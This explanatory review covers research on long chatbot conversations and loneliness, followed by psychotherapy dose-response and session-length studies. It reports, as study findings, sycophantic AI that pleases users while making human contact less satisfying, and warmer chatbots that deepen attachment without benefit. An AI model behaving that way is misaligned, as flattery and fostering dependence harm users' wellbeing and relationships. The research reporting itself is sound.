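The type of chatbot, which the researchers assigned at random, mattered less than how much people used it. In the first version of the paper, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same time with the chatbot. That comparison was unreliable because people given the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, while text users averaged only 4.4. Matching the two groups on time therefore compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of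 the randomisation. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of any assigned condition, though the link with heavier use remained.

But people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer chats rather than the other way round (reverse causation). Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this problem. For example, 1,000 equally lonely people might use a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. In the second week, 100 of them split up with a partner. Their loneliness rises by half a point, which leads them to talk to the chatbot for ten minutes a day instead of five. At the end of the month, the heavier users are half a point lonelier than the rest.

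The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight drops in average loneliness and socialising over the four weeks could be due to the season or the holidays.

Heavy users in this trial also spent far less time with the assistant than people in the worst cases. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest figure was 27.7 minutes. Allan Brooks averaged more than 14 hours a day, about 30 times as long as the trial's heaviest user.

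### Enjoying the chatbot less and missing it more

A warmer chatbot might keep people coming back without doing them any good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. They call the strength of the relationship-seeking behaviour the "dose", a word that in psychotherapy means the amount of treatment.

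In the first conversation, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their mood after a chat was about 2.5 points more positive with the warmer models, and this benefit also shrank over the month.

Users of the warmer models, however, became more attached. They reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. This sadness rose over the month in every group, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, and the typical model released in 2025 was only slightly less warm than these.

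For 23% of participants, the wish to continue grew while enjoyment fell. Because both ratings fluctuate, some people would fit this pattern by chance, so the comparison between randomised groups is more useful. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer model, about one extra person in every 11 showed the pattern.

After four weeks, the warmer models had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People assigned emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 52nd percentiles, which is too small for most people to notice.

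In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Compared with them, people who talked about politics for a month did slightly better, and people who talked about their feelings did about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional chats may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This comparison is observational, because they didn't randomly assign people to one chat or a month of chats. They studied the general population and warn that vulnerable users may react differently.

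### Mood from the first messages to the last

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers far more conversations but does not follow users afterwards. From about 4.5 million conversations, the company's software picked out 131,484 in which people wanted emotional support, personal advice or company. In conversations with at least six user messages, it rated the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a scale from very negative to very positive. On average, users' tone was slightly more positive at the end than at the start.

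This is mildly reassuring, but there are other explanations for the change. As Anthropic points out, people tend to describe a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language. Many also say thank you before they leave. A more positive tone also isn't always a good sign. A man who becomes convinced that his theory will change the world will sound increasingly happy, so a developing mania could count as an improvement. Anthropic left delusions and extreme patterns of use out of its analysis.

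The company found that topics in conversations with more than 50 user messages included psychological trauma, conflicts at work and whether AI is conscious. In longer conversations, counselling or coaching sometimes turned into companionship, which the person hadn't come for. But the average change in mood combines short and long conversations, so a decline in the few longest could easily go unnoticed.

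### Trials from 2026

In the largest experiment, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) randomly assigned 12,365 French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Those assigned to the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Yet they found the conversations pleasant, according to Osmonbekov's report on the trial (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

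The trial assigned the instruction at random, so reverse causation can't explain this result. The result is the best evidence so far that pleasant conversations can go with worse wellbeing over weeks. The harm may be small, though, since the plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), called for a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. The instruction itself might also have caused some of the harm. Thinking about personal worries every day could lower someone's mood even without a chatbot, and the trial had no group that wrote a diary instead.

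In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues assigned 296 new university students to text a chatbot designed to be supportive, text another first-year student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Students felt less negative right after using the chatbot than after journalling, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end of the two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Those who texted another student were also the most likely to keep up the habit after the study.

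In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half of them for 14 days and the rest for one. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day break, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. In short daily surveys, people on the longer break also reported contact with more people than the one-day group did, and this gap widened over the two weeks. Their general emotional state didn't change.

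These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact even when people don't treat it as a friend.

The trial has important limits. The researchers admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the other group. The benefit was also no larger for people who had used AI for more minutes a day, which is some evidence against the idea that time alone does the harm. It was larger for those who had used ChatGPT for more months or years.

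Sycophantic AI may make human company less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they usually get from friends and family. After three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions and nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to someone close to them. When people could choose the AI's style, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

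Not every trial found harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games, and the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later. The urge to return is clearly not unique to chatbots, and it isn't always strong.

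*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, an app that encourages students to take real-world steps such as thanking someone. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students with the app. The researchers suspect that these steps caused the faster fall. If so, a chatbot's effect on loneliness may depend on whether it encourages people to connect with others or keeps them talking to it.

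### Surveys over a year

Longer studies have relied on people's own choices about using chatbots, but they can check whether changes in use came before or after changes in loneliness. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed every survey.

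Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Loneliness may therefore lead to chatbot use as well as result from it. The order in which the two change can't establish causation, because something else, such as a slowly worsening depression, could cause both.

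Heavy use also tends to persist. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship at follow-up. People who were heavily engaged at follow-up spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

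The estimated effects were small. The researchers measured engagement, human contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they had to assume that chatbot use reduced contact. People might instead have turned to Character.AI after losing contact with friends. Almost two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and those people may have fared differently.

### How a long conversation could make distress worse

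Reassurance relieves obsessive fears only briefly, so people keep asking for it. A friend eventually gets tired or changes the subject, but a chatbot can keep answering. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) usually help patients resist asking, so that they learn to live with some doubt. This is good reason to worry about hours of reassurance from a chatbot, but none of the trials above tested its effects. The evidence comes from OCD treatment, simulated users and cases such as that of Brooks, who repeatedly asked for reality checks.

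Two people can also keep going over a problem together without getting closer to solving it, which psychologists call co-rumination. Amanda Rose, who introduced the term in 2002, found that young people who did more of it tended to have closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A chatbot that keeps asking how something felt could similarly make users feel closer to it while lowering their mood.

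Before their trial began, Fréget and colleagues reasoned that daily chats might improve wellbeing by helping people reflect and cope, or worsen it by encouraging them to dwell on their problems. The results fit the second prediction, but the planned measures didn't include rumination, and less time with friends could have produced the same results. Louis Fréget told *Fortune* that he could imagine cases in which AI conversations might "prolong rumination".

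Sleep loss may be the most dangerous effect for some users, because it can trigger or worsen mania. But sleep was not a main outcome in any of the trials above, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases such as Brooks's. Reverse causation is a particular problem, since people often talk to a chatbot at three in the morning because they are already awake and upset. Researchers cannot tell from a message log whether those people would otherwise have gone back to sleep.

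Morrin and colleagues list lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop even if no reply is overtly unsafe. A judge model could give a passing score to every message in a conversation that kept a manic person awake all night.

The evidence is strongest for reduced contact with other people. In France, people assigned to talk to AI ate alone more often, and in the American trial, people who gave up AI saw more of others. Both trials assigned AI use at random, so the effect is probably real. But the French conversations were brief, and few of the American ones were personal. Longer sessions leave less time for other people, though someone alone late at night may have had nobody to see anyway.

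### How a long conversation could help

Feeling heard is the benefit with the most direct evidence. People in Ibrahim's experiments preferred the AI that made them feel most understood. In Kirk's trial, the warmer models scored about 10 points higher than the colder ones on how understood and connected users felt, although these feelings faded over the month. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) has its main finding as its title. That finding is compatible with the French result if the relief is short-lived.

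Talking can also calm people down. The students who texted a chatbot felt less negative afterwards than those who kept a journal, and Anthropic's users sounded a little more positive by the end of their conversations. Crisis lines are a closer comparison for someone in acute distress. Morrin's viewpoint cites research showing that callers often improve during supported contact, but trained people answer those calls and can send help.

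There is less evidence that long conversations help people reach a plan. The Flourish trial supports the general idea, because the app pointed students towards specific actions, but it didn't test long conversations. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, automated classifiers found that ChatGPT suggested social activities in about 15% of its text messages. The trial didn't test whether people followed these suggestions or became less lonely as a result.

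Some of these benefits may have a limit. Once a person feels calmer and has decided to phone their doctor in the morning, another two hours may add little while they lose more sleep. Long sessions would then become less worthwhile as they go on, but this is only a hypothesis. For someone with suicidal thoughts who is waiting for a friend to arrive, two more hours of calm company could be well worth a bad night's sleep.

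### The missing experiment on session length

No known study has randomly assigned distressed people to shorter or longer sessions with an AI assistant. Existing trials tested other variables, mostly with students or members of the general population, and asked participants to converse for only a few minutes a day.

| Trial | What the researchers assigned at random | Contact with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
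| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and the topic | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 5–10 minutes each weekday for four weeks |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Chatbot or word games | 10 minutes a day for 21 days |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal chats or usual behaviour | At least one brief chat a day for 28 days |
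| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Usual use before and after the break |

Even the French and American trials, which changed how much people used AI, can't separate the effect of session length from that of total time. Fourteen five-minute chats and one 70-minute chat take the same total time, but only the long one might keep someone up past midnight or give a worry time to build. It might also be the only one long enough for a frightened person to calm down.

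## How benefit changes with the number of psychotherapy sessions

Psychotherapy researchers have spent forty years studying how much each extra session of therapy helps. A session is one appointment with a therapist, usually weekly, so these studies cover contact spread over months rather than one long night. They are still useful for thinking about chatbots because most patients, like most chatbot users, have some say in when they stop, which makes the effect of length hard to measure.

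### The dose-effect curve

In 1986 the psychologist Kenneth Howard and colleagues borrowed the word "dose" from drug research and treated one session of therapy as one unit of medication. Researchers still use this definition, including Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*. Howard's team pooled 15 studies with 2,431 patients. About half of the patients had measurably improved by session 8 and about three-quarters by session 26, according to the summary by De Geest and Meganck (2019), in *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?*

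Howard used a probit model, in which the share of people who have improved follows the normal distribution as the logarithm of the number of sessions grows. A curve of this kind that passes through his two published points is:

share improved = Φ(0.57 × ln(sessions ÷ 8))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a distance from the average, in standard deviations, into the share of people below that point. At session 8 the logarithm is zero, and Φ(0) is 50%. At session 26 the logarithm is 1.18. Multiplying it by 0.57 gives 0.67, and Φ(0.67) is 75%.

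| Sessions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 26 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share improved | 12% | 21% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 86% |

Each session between 1 and 8 adds about 5 percentage points, while each between 26 and 52 adds less than half a percentage point. But many different curves would pass through the same two data points, so the values for one session and for 52 come only from the model.

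The estimates from Howard's team don't necessarily mean that each session helps a patient less than the one before. The team suggested that services could use the estimates as a guide when setting session limits, but didn't regard 26 sessions as the most anyone could benefit from.

The curve also doesn't show how many people would have improved without therapy. Twenty-six weekly sessions take six months, and many people recover from depression in that time anyway. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* (Carey, Huddy and Griffiths, 2019) cites an estimate that 53% of people with untreated major depression recover within a year.

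### The good-enough level

*Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression* (Barkham, Rees and colleagues, 1996) offers another explanation for the flattening curve. In its good-enough-level model, people improve at different speeds and leave therapy when they feel well enough, so their progress determines how long therapy lasts rather than the other way round.

This can flatten an average. Suppose, for example, that half of a clinic's patients improve by 2 points per session on a distress questionnaire and the other half by 0.5 points. Everyone leaves after improving by 10 points and stays well.

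| After session | Gain of a fast improver | Gain of a slow improver | Average gain | Rise in the average per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |

After session 5, the average rises only a fifth as fast as before because the fast improvers have left treatment. Nobody's progress has slowed, and a slow improver gains as much from the twentieth session as from the first. If the clinic looked only at the average and capped treatment at five sessions, half of its patients would leave with a quarter of the improvement they could have had. If patients improved at many different speeds instead of two, the sharp bend would become a smooth curve much like Howard's.

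In this example everyone gains 10 points, so people who stay longer do no better than people who leave early. If some slow improvers gave up before reaching 10 points, longer treatments would look worse than shorter ones.

Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, found that pattern in 1,472 patients of British primary care services. They counted patients as recovered if their scores had improved by more than measurement error could explain and had moved into the normal range. The recovery rate was 88% among people who attended one session and 62% among those who attended twelve. The rate was probably lower at twelve sessions because people with milder or more responsive problems had already got better and left, not because the extra sessions harmed anyone. The study also included only planned endings, so the 88% excludes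 anyone who came once, disliked it and never returned.

Including patients who dropped out can reverse the relationship between number of sessions and improvement. Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, studied 4,034 depressed patients in one English city, including those who dropped out. Patients who attended more sessions improved more on a 27-point depression scale, by about a point per session up to session 7, after which improvement levelled off at around 9 points. But 87% of the dropouts left before session 8, and dropping out was associated with about 6 points less improvement. Part of the early rise is therefore probably due to who stayed in therapy rather than to the extra sessions.

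Later studies support parts of both models. *Rates of Change in Naturalistic Psychotherapy* (Baldwin and colleagues, 2009) followed 4,676 patients and found that how fast people improved varied with how many sessions they eventually attended, as the good-enough-level model predicts. *Dose-Effect Relationship in Routine Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Stulz, Lutz and colleagues, 2013) also found slower change in longer treatments. But it found that progress tended to level off within treatments of every length, so differences in when people leave can't fully explain the flattening.

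*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) combined 15 studies and found no overall association between treatment length and outcome. The correlation was −0.24, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.70 to 0.36, so the relationship could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive. People in longer treatments started with slightly worse symptoms and improved more slowly.

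Fourteen of those 15 studies used routine records. In the other, the 1996 trial, Barkham and colleagues randomly assigned 212 depressed patients to 8 or 16 sessions. According to Payne and colleagues, the share of patients who had improved rose at a roughly steady rate, and that rate was higher in the shorter treatment. The researchers had fixed the number of sessions, so people leaving when they felt better can't explain the difference. Perhaps patients and therapists work faster when they know treatment will end soon.

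### How many sessions people need in practice

Howard's estimates look optimistic for ordinary clinics. In 2002, Hansen, Lambert and Forman reported that patients in routine care attended about five sessions on average and that only 20% improved, compared with 39% at session 5 on the curve above, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of improvement. According to De Geest and Meganck, Hansen's team concluded that session limits should be well above 20 for more than half of patients to make a clinically significant gain.

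*The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies* (Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett, 2019) reviews 26 studies of routine care and puts the best number of sessions between 4 and 26. Much of this range comes from differences in how researchers define improvement and which patients they study. In training clinics, half of the patients had improved by more than measurement error after 7–14 sessions, but it took 11–19 sessions for half to also reach the normal range. One study in the review estimated that half of patients would recover from acute symptoms in 5 sessions and from chronic symptoms in 14. Fewer than half of patients with long-standing personality problems had recovered after 52 sessions. People receiving cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis needed at least 15 sessions before their symptoms fell significantly.

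The statistical method matters too. Six of the studies used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live. At each session, the researchers take the n people who are still attending and have not yet improved, and count the d who improve at that session. The estimated chance of having improved by session s is:

1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ)

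People who quit are no longer counted in n, so using the formula means assuming that they would have improved at the same rate as those who stayed. Suppose 100 people start therapy and 10 improve at the first session. Of the other 90, 45 then quit, and 9 of the 45 who stay improve at the second session. The formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, although only 19 of the 100 people have improved. If people mostly quit because therapy isn't helping them, 28% is too high.

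#### Time to response in depression

*Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* (Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, August 2026) followed 7,161 adults with at least moderate depression at an American online therapy provider for up to 48 sessions. Some of the researchers work for the provider. The study has better data than most because patients filled in a depression questionnaire before 95% of their sessions. At some point, 67.9% of patients had a response, meaning that their score fell by at least half. The median first response came at session 6, and 82% of first responses came by session 12.

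Roughly a third of all patients had responded by session 6, about 56% by session 12 and about 65% by session 24. The first figure is below half because the median of six sessions covers only patients who responded at all.

A first response can also reflect a single good week. The longer someone with an up-and-down mood attends, the more chances they have to record one low symptom score, just as a longer chat gives a model more chances to write one bad reply. The share of people who have ever responded can only rise. At their last recorded session, 66% of the responders still met the definition of response, or about 45% of all patients.

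The speed of response varied a great deal with people's circumstances. Forand and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical patient in good health with one mild diagnosis had an 81% chance of responding within 12 sessions, compared with 47% for one with severe depression, trauma, chronic pain and poor health. Among the 778 people still attending after 24 sessions without a response, these starting characteristics no longer helped to predict who would respond later, but progress so far and week-to-week variation in symptoms did. Forand and colleagues advise reviewing the treatment at that point, and think a uniform limit on sessions would serve patients poorly.

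### How often people meet

In a study of university counselling included in Robinson and colleagues' review, weekly and fortnightly clients were equally likely to recover in the end, but the fortnightly clients needed more sessions to do so. This suggests that the benefit of each session depends partly on how closely sessions are spaced, and that ten sessions would do more good over ten weeks than over twenty.

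That study did not randomly assign clients to a schedule, so those who came weekly may have differed from the others in other ways. Robinson and colleagues concluded only that weekly therapy appears to speed up improvement compared with less frequent sessions. Even weekly therapy leaves more than 160 hours a week for sleep, work and other relationships, so we can't infer from this comparison whether several hours of conversation every day would help or harm.

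Digital therapies allow much more variation in dose. *Dose-response relationship in digital psychological therapies for people with psychosis* (Fialho, Yiend and colleagues, 2025) defines total dose as the number of weeks times the contacts per week times the length of each contact. Ten weeks of two 50-minute sessions a week come to 1,000 minutes. The 19 trials reviewed had between 6 and 250 planned sessions, totalling 3 to 80 hours.

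Across the trials, no measure of dose was significantly related to the change in symptoms. This is weak evidence that dose doesn't matter. The therapies had only a small effect on average (0.14 standard deviations), so there was little benefit for differences in dose to explain. The therapies also ranged from computer exercises to virtual reality, so programmes that differed in length usually differed in type too. These results don't show what happens when someone with psychosis talks freely to a chatbot for 80 hours.

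### Limits on the number of sessions

Therapists have experimented with limits on the length of therapy since Freud, who set an end date for the patient known as the "Wolf Man" because he thought progress had stalled. Today insurers and health services often set limits to save money. De Geest and Meganck reviewed 28 studies and concluded that setting a limit in advance changes what happens in therapy.

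A time limit can give therapy structure and motivate people, and in one early study, clients' ratings and psychological tests favoured time-limited therapy even though the counsellors liked it less. But more than two-thirds of 18 American therapists interviewed in another study said their lack of control over the length of treatment hindered its success. They reported dealing with surface problems and leaving the causes alone. Australian psychologists who had between one and seven sessions per client said they became more directive, and some worried that clients had too little control. Some thought the limit threatened the alliance, the working bond between client and therapist, while others found they could build it faster. Much of this evidence is therapists' opinion, and therapists have reasons to dislike limits that insurers impose.

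The review also reports that clients often assumed the number of sessions their insurer had approved was the number they needed to get well, so someone who still felt ill when those sessions ended could easily conclude that they had failed.

If people behave differently when they know about a limit, researchers can't predict the effect of an eight-session limit from how patients are doing at session 8 of open-ended therapy. Those patients may have left the hardest subject for session 12.

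Carey and colleagues object to the drug metaphor because every pill in a bottle contains the same substance, whereas a course of CBT involves different activities each week and the patient does much of the work. They also say that people often misinterpret trials. A trial in which 16 sessions of a therapy work better than no treatment shows that 16 are enough for some people, not that 16 are necessary. British guidelines nevertheless recommended 16 to 20 sessions of CBT for depression and at least 16 for psychosis. Carey and colleagues argue that such numbers lengthen waiting lists and encourage therapists to concentrate on keeping people in treatment.

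The metaphor is still useful as shorthand for the amount of contact, but it misleads when people assume that every unit is the same and has the same effect on everyone.

### What carries over to chatbots

Researchers studying the dose of a chatbot first have to decide what to count. A therapy session has a roughly standard length and is led by a trained person, while a chatbot session might last three turns or three hundred. Turns are easy to count, but they differ from one another even more than therapy sessions do. For example, a reply that questions a delusion and one that endorses it each count as one turn. If the model's behaviour drifts during a conversation, turn 200 may be a different kind of treatment from turn 2. A sensible study would record turns, minutes, time of day and the gaps between sessions, along with some measure of what the model wrote.

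The therapy curves can't be used to set a time limit for a chat, because a therapy session doesn't correspond to a message or an hour of chat. Twenty-six 50-minute sessions come to about 22 hours over six months, and Allan Brooks spent that long with ChatGPT in less than two days. The curves also show how many people got better, whereas a safety limit would depend mainly on how many got worse.

Because people can stop when they choose, comparing long and short conversations is at least as prone to bias with chatbots as it is in therapy. People in a worse state may talk to a chatbot for longer, just as people who improve slowly stay in therapy for more sessions. Users could therefore be more distressed at the end of long chats than short ones, even if every turn had helped a little. The opposite bias is also possible, because people who find the chatbot useless may leave within minutes, and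 the users who remain would make it look more helpful than it is.

Payne and colleagues' preferred remedy is a randomised trial, with an analysis that allows for people who don't stick to their assigned dose. Suppose researchers randomly encourage one group of users to have shorter chats. That group averages 40 minutes and the other 60, and the first group ends up 2 points less distressed. Dividing 2 points by 20 minutes gives 0.1 points less distress for each minute cut. This calculation assumes that every minute has the same effect.

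The calculation also requires that the assignment affect people only by changing how long they talk. A gentle suggestion to finish early might meet that condition, but a hard cut-off probably wouldn't, because being cut off during a crisis could upset someone however long they had already talked.

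## How long a single therapy session should last

Dose-response studies usually count every session as one unit, but a session can last half an hour or a whole day. Most British therapists keep to 50 minutes, and many American ones to 45. These lengths are based more on custom and scheduling than on evidence, and in the few direct comparisons, adding or removing half an hour made little difference. An all-night chatbot conversation is less like a standard session than like intensive trauma treatment, the marathon encounter groups of the 1960s, debriefing after accidents or calls to crisis lines.

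### Where the 50-minute hour came from

People often credit Freud with the 50-minute session. Brett Kahr of the Freud Museum London disputes this in *The big issue*, an article from BACP, the British counsellors' professional body. Archives suggest that Freud's sessions lasted 55 minutes, and nobody knows exactly when or where 50 became the norm. The most likely reason for it is that a therapist who starts every session on the hour then has ten minutes between clients.

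Freud (1913), in *On Beginning the Treatment*, explained why he reserved a particular hour for each patient, six days a week, and charged for it whether or not they came. Under looser arrangements, patients missed so many appointments that his income suffered, and they tended to miss them just when the work promised to be most important. But he gave some patients more than an hour a day, because they took most of an hour to begin to open up.

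Other analysts did not fix the length of their sessions. Jacques Lacan might keep a patient for hours or send them away after a few minutes. In the United States, insurance now strongly influences session length, with separate billing codes for sessions of 30, 45 and 60 minutes. The review *Couple therapy in the 2020s* leaves open whether custom, cost or effectiveness has kept the weekly hour standard.

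A fixed length can be useful even if the number of minutes is arbitrary. Kahr argues that predictable timing reassures people who couldn't rely on their carers as children. A therapist writing in Psychiatric Times (2026) ends each appointment by telling the patient it is time to stop for today. The patient can then see the ending as part of their original agreement to meet for 45 minutes rather than as a reaction to what they just said.

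Giving patients some control over the time need not disrupt the service either. Timothy Carey, one of the critics of the drug metaphor for therapy, let National Health Service patients in Scotland book their own appointments, including two in a row if an hour seemed too short. According to BACP, far fewer patients missed their appointments. But patients had to book any extra time in advance, and sessions still had to end by the time the clinic closed in the evening.

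### Comparing shorter and longer sessions

A 1976 study of a brief, emotionally expressive therapy compared 30 minutes twice a week, an hour once a week and two hours every fortnight, which all average an hour a week. BACP reports that outcomes did not depend on the schedule, although clients preferred having more time to talk. Evidently, people can like long sessions without benefiting more from them, as the chatbot trials also found.

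Turner and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 94 American students to therapy sessions of 30 or 50 minutes, with a maximum of eight sessions each. Vonk's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Short-Term Treatment at a University Counseling Center* reports that both groups improved equally. The study had no untreated group, so some students might have recovered without therapy, which would hide a difference between the two lengths. The therapists found it stressful to see two clients an hour without a break.

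In the older experiment *Five-Minute Psychotherapy*, hospital ward patients did better with frequent 5-minute sessions than with 25-minute ones. The researchers expected results to differ for other patients and other kinds of therapy.

#### Sixty or ninety minutes of exposure

The best comparisons of session length come from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The patient repeatedly describes the traumatic memory aloud in vivid detail (imaginal exposure) and, between sessions, practises going to places they have avoided. The standard session lasts 90 minutes, which is hard to schedule in clinics that book by the hour.

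Nacasch, Huppert and colleagues (2015), in *Are 60-Minute Prolonged Exposure Sessions With 20-Minute Imaginal Exposure to Traumatic Memories*, randomly assigned 39 veterans to 60-minute sessions with 20 minutes of imaginal exposure or 90-minute sessions with 40 minutes. They tested whether the shorter sessions were non-inferior, meaning not worse than the standard 90-minute sessions by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The shorter sessions pass if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average symptom scores (short minus long) is below that margin.

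Short sessions would count as no worse than longer ones if the confidence interval for their disadvantage stayed below 7 points on a PTSD interview scale. Its upper end was 6.00 after treatment and 6.77 six months later, so they narrowly met that standard. With so few patients, the data were still compatible with a disadvantage of nearly 7 points.

Edna Foa's team repeated the comparison with 160 American service members, who each had 8–15 sessions, in *The Efficacy of 90-Min Versus 60-Min Sessions of Prolonged Exposure for PTSD* (2022). This trial set a stricter limit on how much worse the shorter sessions could be, 4.69 points on an 80-point scale, and they stayed within it after treatment and at three and six months. Patients also improved no less per session, so they did not need extra sessions to make up for the lost time. The 60-minute sessions differed only in their shorter imaginal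 exposure, according to *Prolonged Exposure Therapy for PTSD* (2023), a summary from CDMRP, the US military's medical research programme. The trial therefore halved the most demanding part of the session with little or no loss of benefit.

In the smaller trial, patients in Nacasch's 60-minute group calmed down less than the other group, both within sessions and from one to the next, yet their negative beliefs changed as much and their symptoms fell by a similar amount. Some exposure therapists have long thought that fear must subside within the session, but a session may not have to continue until the distress has gone, at least if the patient knows when the next one is. This bears on very long conversations, where it can seem natural to keep talking until a frightened person has calmed down.

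#### Longer sessions of EMDR

One result favours longer sessions. In eye-movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a patient recalls a traumatic event while their eyes follow a moving object, often the therapist's finger. *Efficacy of Eye-Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing for Patients with Posttraumatic-Stress Disorder* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2014) combined 26 randomised trials and compared those with sessions of more than 60 minutes to those with shorter ones. The table gives the average improvement over the control group, in standard deviations.

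| Outcome | Sessions of 60 minutes or less | Sessions over 60 minutes | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.30 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Anxiety | 0.35 | 0.86 | Yes |
| PTSD symptoms | 0.50 | 0.84 | No |
| Subjective distress | 1.08 | 0.96 | No |

The gaps for depression and anxiety are large, but nobody randomly assigned patients to long or short sessions, and the trials differed in many other ways. For example, all three trials that treated children and reported session length used sessions of an hour or less. The difference was not significant for PTSD symptoms, the main target of the treatment. When the researchers used the exact number of minutes instead of a 60-minute cut-off, they found no relationship between session length and any of the four outcomes.

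They also looked at nine features of the trials across four outcomes, which made about 35 comparisons. If none of the features mattered, one or two of those comparisons would probably still look significant by chance. Longer EMDR sessions may help some patients, but the randomised comparisons of exposure therapy are better evidence, and they show no clear benefit from the extra half-hour.

### Many hours of treatment in a few days

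Several trials have compressed a whole course of trauma therapy into a week or two. There was good reason to expect this to work less well, because exposure is supposed to teach a patient that a feared memory or place is safe, and people often retain more of what they learn when they spread out practice.

Foa and colleagues (2018) compared ten sessions of prolonged exposure over two weeks with ten over eight weeks. The comparison involved 219 people, according to *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders* (Juul, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2023). The two schedules gave similar results, and the gains from the two-week course lasted at least six months. But all the patients attended one American military clinic, where only three therapists treated them.

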